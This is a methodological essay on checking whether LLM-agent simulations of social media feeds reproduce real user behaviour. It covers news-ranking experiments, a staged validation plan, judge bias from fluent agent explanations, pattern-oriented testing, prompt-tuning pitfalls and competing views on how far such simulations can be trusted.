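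Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, tested several ways of drawing attention to news. At each of 20 steps, 13,835 agents received a feed of 40 real posts from Twitter/X and could like, comment, repost or follow. News attracted 1.1 per cent of these actions in the ordinary feed, 7.6 per cent when the researchers added two news posts and 12.0 per cent when they added four. When they put two added posts in first and third place, the share rose to 40.8 per cent.

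Li and colleagues advise caution about the size of this effect, although it looks like a strong case for moving news to the top. In the ordinary feed, the first three posts received 70 per cent of all engagement, and the first post did equally well whether or not it was news. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, whereas the model receives all 40 posts as one long text and may give extra weight to the beginning.

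Suppose a team wants to test the same rule for a real network. It claims that moving two news posts to the top of every feed for 30 days will raise the share of reactions that go to news by at least 3 percentage points and cut total reactions by no more than 5 per cent. The table sets out a plan with example numerical limits. A real team would set its own before the first run.

| Step | What the team does | What stops the project |
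|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Writes it down with the decision that depends on it | No possible result would change the decision |
| Pick the behaviours | Measures how reactions fall off down the feed, how soon users reply and whom they reply to again | The network's records don't show which posts users saw |
| Hold back real data | Sets up the simulation with 10 thirty-day periods and tests it on 30 others, some from after the model's training | Errors are much larger for the periods after training |
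| Repeat the runs | Runs the old and new rules 30 times each, with two language models | The two models disagree about the direction of the effect |
| Compare sequences and individuals | Compares reply times, repeated contacts and the spread of activity among users | The top three posts' share of reactions is wrong by over 5 points, or the most active 1% of users' share by over a third |
| Show judges matched pairs | Gives moderators 100 pairs of weekly logs, one real and one simulated | Moderators find a fault that affects reactions, and a search finds it in over 5% of agents |
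| Change the conditions | Simulates a change whose effect on real users is known | The effect has the wrong direction, or is under half or over twice the real one |

A team that stops can repair the simulation and test it again, but it needs new real data because it has already seen the answers in the old set.

### Thirty simulated months and thirty real ones

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* is a good model for the middle of this plan. It based its simulation settings on 10 thirty-day periods of the Voat technology forum, then compared 30 simulated months with 30 different real months.

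| Measure | Simulation | Real forum |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 610 | 591 |
| Posts that open a thread | 593 | 569 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
| Clustering (how often a user's contacts are also in contact with each other) | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| Connections with repeated contact | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| Opening posts written by the most active 1% of users | 5.1% | 30.4% |

The close matches in the first two rows are less impressive than they look, because the researchers had set the number of users and the rate of posting from the forum's data. The simulation did worse on features they had not set directly. On the real forum, about six people typically wrote almost a third of the opening posts. A ranking rule that drove those six away could empty the forum, but the simulation would show little effect.

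The forum's records also don't show what people read without reacting, so the researchers had to guess how often agents should read or search. That was acceptable for a general comparison with the forum. A team testing a ranking rule couldn't proceed on such guesses, because it couldn't tell how a post's position affects real users. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that suitable records can be collected with a browser extension. Consenting users installed one that recorded 196 million items they saw and 84 million of their reactions.

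The published intervals also show why one run isn't enough. They imply a standard deviation of about 47 comments between simulated months, or 5 per cent of the average, which is as large as the fall in reactions that the team's claim allows. A team would need about 17 runs of each rule to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5 per cent change in comments. Real months varied far more, with a standard deviation of about 262 comments, partly because the forum changed over the years while the simulation kept the same settings. Still, the difference means the simulation gives little idea of how unusual a real month can be.

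Adding agents to a run does not replace further runs, because agents in the same run influence one another. *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) therefore recommends comparing whole runs in pairs instead of counting each generated post as separate evidence. The plan uses two models because some effects depend on the model. In the same paper, ranking posts by the agents' votes made the posts' wording more alike with both the smaller and the larger models tested, but the feed suppressed minority views only with some models.

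*From Who They Are to How They Act* (2026) offers a useful method for comparing individuals. Its researchers sorted real users into seven groups by how they take part, without looking at the agents, and then compared users' and agents' positions in the repost network. Separating people who mostly repost from people who mostly write posts shows when a simulation has the wrong mix of the two, even if the total is correct.

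### Judges who see actions without the reasons

Agents built on language models can explain everything they do, and the explanations may persuade judges to accept decisions that make no sense. Taillandier and colleagues call this the fluency fallacy. For instance, an agent might reply to a post that never appeared in its feed and give a thoughtful reason.

They propose a way to measure the problem. Judges rate how plausible each of many decisions is, and the researcher checks separately which decisions were valid, for example by searching the log for the post. The index is then

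$$FF = 1-P(\text{a valid decision gets a higher rating than an invalid one})$$

where the researcher draws one decision of each kind at random and counts a tie as half. If judges rate the valid decision higher in 220 of 400 such pairs and there are no ties, the index is 0.45. At 0.5 their ratings are no better than guessing, and above 0.5 the ratings are misleading. Taillandier and colleagues have not yet measured it in a study. They suspect that experts on the people being simulated may be especially easy to mislead if they know little about modelling, which would be awkward, since those experts are otherwise the best judges.

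Their main remedy is to show judges only states and actions. In the plan, moderators compare two lists of what a user did and when, one from a real user and one from a simulated user with a similar number of posts. The lists should omit the agents' stated reasons, but not all text. Moderators judging a quarrel, for example, need to read an insult because it changes how other users react.

### Checking the response against known experiments

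Li and colleagues compared their agents with people in an earlier experiment on YouTube, where researchers had nudged the recommendations towards news. They divided the rise in news's share of engagement by the rise in its share of the feed:

| Study | Rise in share of feed | Rise in share of engagement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, two news posts added | 4.93 points | 6.55 points | 1.33 |
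| Agents, four news posts added | 9.86 | 10.98 | 1.11 |
| People on YouTube | 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |

The ratios are similar, but the agents' ratio falls as the amount of news rises. If that trend continued, an 11.99-point rise in news in the feed would increase the agents' engagement share by about 13 points, compared with 16 for people. The measures also differ, since the agents liked and shared posts while the people watched videos. Under the plan's limits, the simulation still passes for *adding* news. This doesn't validate moving news to the top, which had the largest effect in the simulation and which Li and colleagues could not compare with any human experiment.

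A more demanding test comes from an experiment on the social network X, in which Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched the ranking algorithm on for some users and off for others. Science Media Centre Spain reports that nearly 5,000 Americans took part for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off had no comparable effect. The University of St.Gallen attributes this to users continuing to follow accounts they had found through the algorithm. A simulation can reproduce this result only if following an account has a lasting effect on what the agent sees. Li and colleagues' agents could follow accounts, but their feeds were drawn at random, so they would probably fail this test.

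The experiment also has to come from the network being simulated. Stray and colleagues gave 9,386 people either their usual feeds or one of five alternative rankings for up to six months. On average, the alternatives reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but increased it by 0.32 on X. No simulation of social media in general could match all three results. Some real effects are too small for a rough simulation to test. The same rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by only about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

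A match is stronger evidence if the result can't have been in the language model's training data. Stray and colleagues published in March 2026, so their findings are a better test of a model trained before then than of a newer one.

### Matching several patterns at once

Pattern-oriented modelling, which Grimm and colleagues set out in 2005, combines the separate comparisons in this plan into one test. The team rejects any version of the simulation that doesn't reproduce all the chosen patterns. For a forum, the patterns could be how quickly users reply to each other, how unequally they post over a month and how their network of contacts grows over a year.

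Checking a simulation against several patterns works because a wrong model can easily match one pattern by luck. Suppose a team has 1,000 wrong versions of a simulation, each with a one-in-five chance of matching any given pattern. About 200 will match the first pattern, but only about 8 will match all three if the team checks three. This assumes that the patterns are independent. The numbers of posts, comments and active users tend to rise and fall together, so matching all three is hardly better evidence than matching one.

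Failures can also suggest what to repair. In the Voat simulation, no agent could act more than 10 times per round, which probably helps explain why the simulation had no equivalent of the forum's six most active people. The agents also had no memory of one another, which may explain why they returned to the same contacts less often than real users did. The team could change one of these features and see whether the corresponding pattern improves without making the others worse.

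Taillandier and colleagues warn that the method is weaker for agents run by language models, because nobody can read the rule that failed. Rejecting a version shows that something is wrong but not which assumption to change.

### Tuning the prompt, and paying for the runs

When the output looks wrong, the easiest remedy is to reword the prompt until it looks right. Larooij and Törnberg found that this was what "calibration" usually meant in the simulations they reviewed. If a team tries 20 prompts, and each has a 10 per cent chance of passing a check by luck, the chance that at least one passes is

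$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

A prompt can also determine the result, for example by saying that users read the top of the feed first. The team should therefore adjust prompts using only the 10 set-up periods, record every version and fix the final one before looking at the other 30. It should then repeat the test with several rewordings that mean the same thing. If an effect disappears when "you enjoy reading the news" becomes "you like to keep up with the news", the team should attribute it to the prompt's wording rather than to users' behaviour.

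All this repetition is expensive. Li and colleagues began with 15,000 agents and called the model once per agent at each of 20 steps, for a total of 300,000 calls. Thirty repetitions with two models would take 18 million. Teams can save money by using fewer agents or smaller models, but either may change the behaviour they want to study. Starting with the cheapest check that could end the project is safer. To learn how a post's position affects an agent, a team can place each of 100 posts at each of 40 positions, using only 4,000 calls. It can then shuffle the order of the posts in the prompt while stating each post's place in the feed, to see whether the agent responds to the stated place or to what it reads first.

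Simple alternatives are also worth testing. Taillandier and colleagues suggest a basic rule fitted to the same real data, such as a fixed chance of reacting at each position in the feed. The team could also ask a model directly to forecast the effect of the new ranking rule. If either the basic rule or the forecast matches the known experimental results as closely as the simulated network does, the team has no reason to use the network.

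### How far to trust such simulations

Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that the main weakness of these simulations is that the agents vary too little and behave like an "average persona". One example is a game in which players guess two-thirds of the average guess. Like people, GPT-4 favoured 33, 50 and 66, but it chose other numbers much less often than they do. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies, 14 of which compared their results with human behaviour. All 14 checked the average, but only 9 checked the variation, and most of those 9 found less variation than among people.

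They conclude that a simulation with the right average but too little variation can support claims about the general pattern of a group's behaviour, but not exact proportions or the path of any individual. By this standard, the team could say that moving news up attracts more reactions, but it would need a simulation with realistic variation to support its figure of 3 percentage points. Taillandier and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept exploratory work if the pattern holds across new runs, rewordings and different models, and if it leads to a prediction that researchers can test on people. They consider precise forecasts unsupported when they rest on language models alone.

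Larooij and Törnberg are more sceptical. In their view, people trusted older simulations either because they matched detailed data or because they were simple enough for anyone to see how they worked, as with Schelling's model of segregation. Simulations with language models have so far seldom matched detailed data, and they are too complicated to understand so easily.

Anthis and colleagues argue that researchers can make progress on each of the main problems: too little variety, bias against particular groups, excessive agreeableness, unhumanlike inner workings and poor performance in new situations. Most studies have used only a fraction of the available remedies, such as prompts with much more detail about each person, or further training on social science data. Their strongest evidence is a study of 70 experiments with representative samples of Americans. GPT-4's predictions of the experiments'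 effects had a correlation of 0.91 with the real ones, after adjustment for measurement error. That corresponds to about 83 per cent of the variation, not the 91 per cent that Anthis and colleagues report.

That is impressive, although ordinary people who made the same predictions reached 0.84. Anthis and colleagues point out that the study did not report how well GPT-4 predicted the effects that people found hard to predict, where a simulation would be most useful. The researchers also only asked GPT-4 how people would respond to particular messages, so its success is weak evidence that it could simulate a network where thousands of agents influence one another for a month.

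Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot studies and exploration, where a false lead does little harm, and Wu and colleagues would allow much the same. The two groups disagree more about whether better models and methods will remove the limits, and further argument is unlikely to settle this. Anthis and colleagues suggest that researchers publish a simulation's predictions before running the human experiment, alongside forecasts by human experts. Some newer work is moving in this direction. For example, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, used simulated households to estimate consumer confidence for periods after their model's training data ended.

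Li and colleagues have produced a prediction that others could test. Their agents reacted about one and a half times as often to news posts that seemed to come from a celebrity as to posts in the same positions under the news organisation's own name. The researchers know of no comparable experiment with people.
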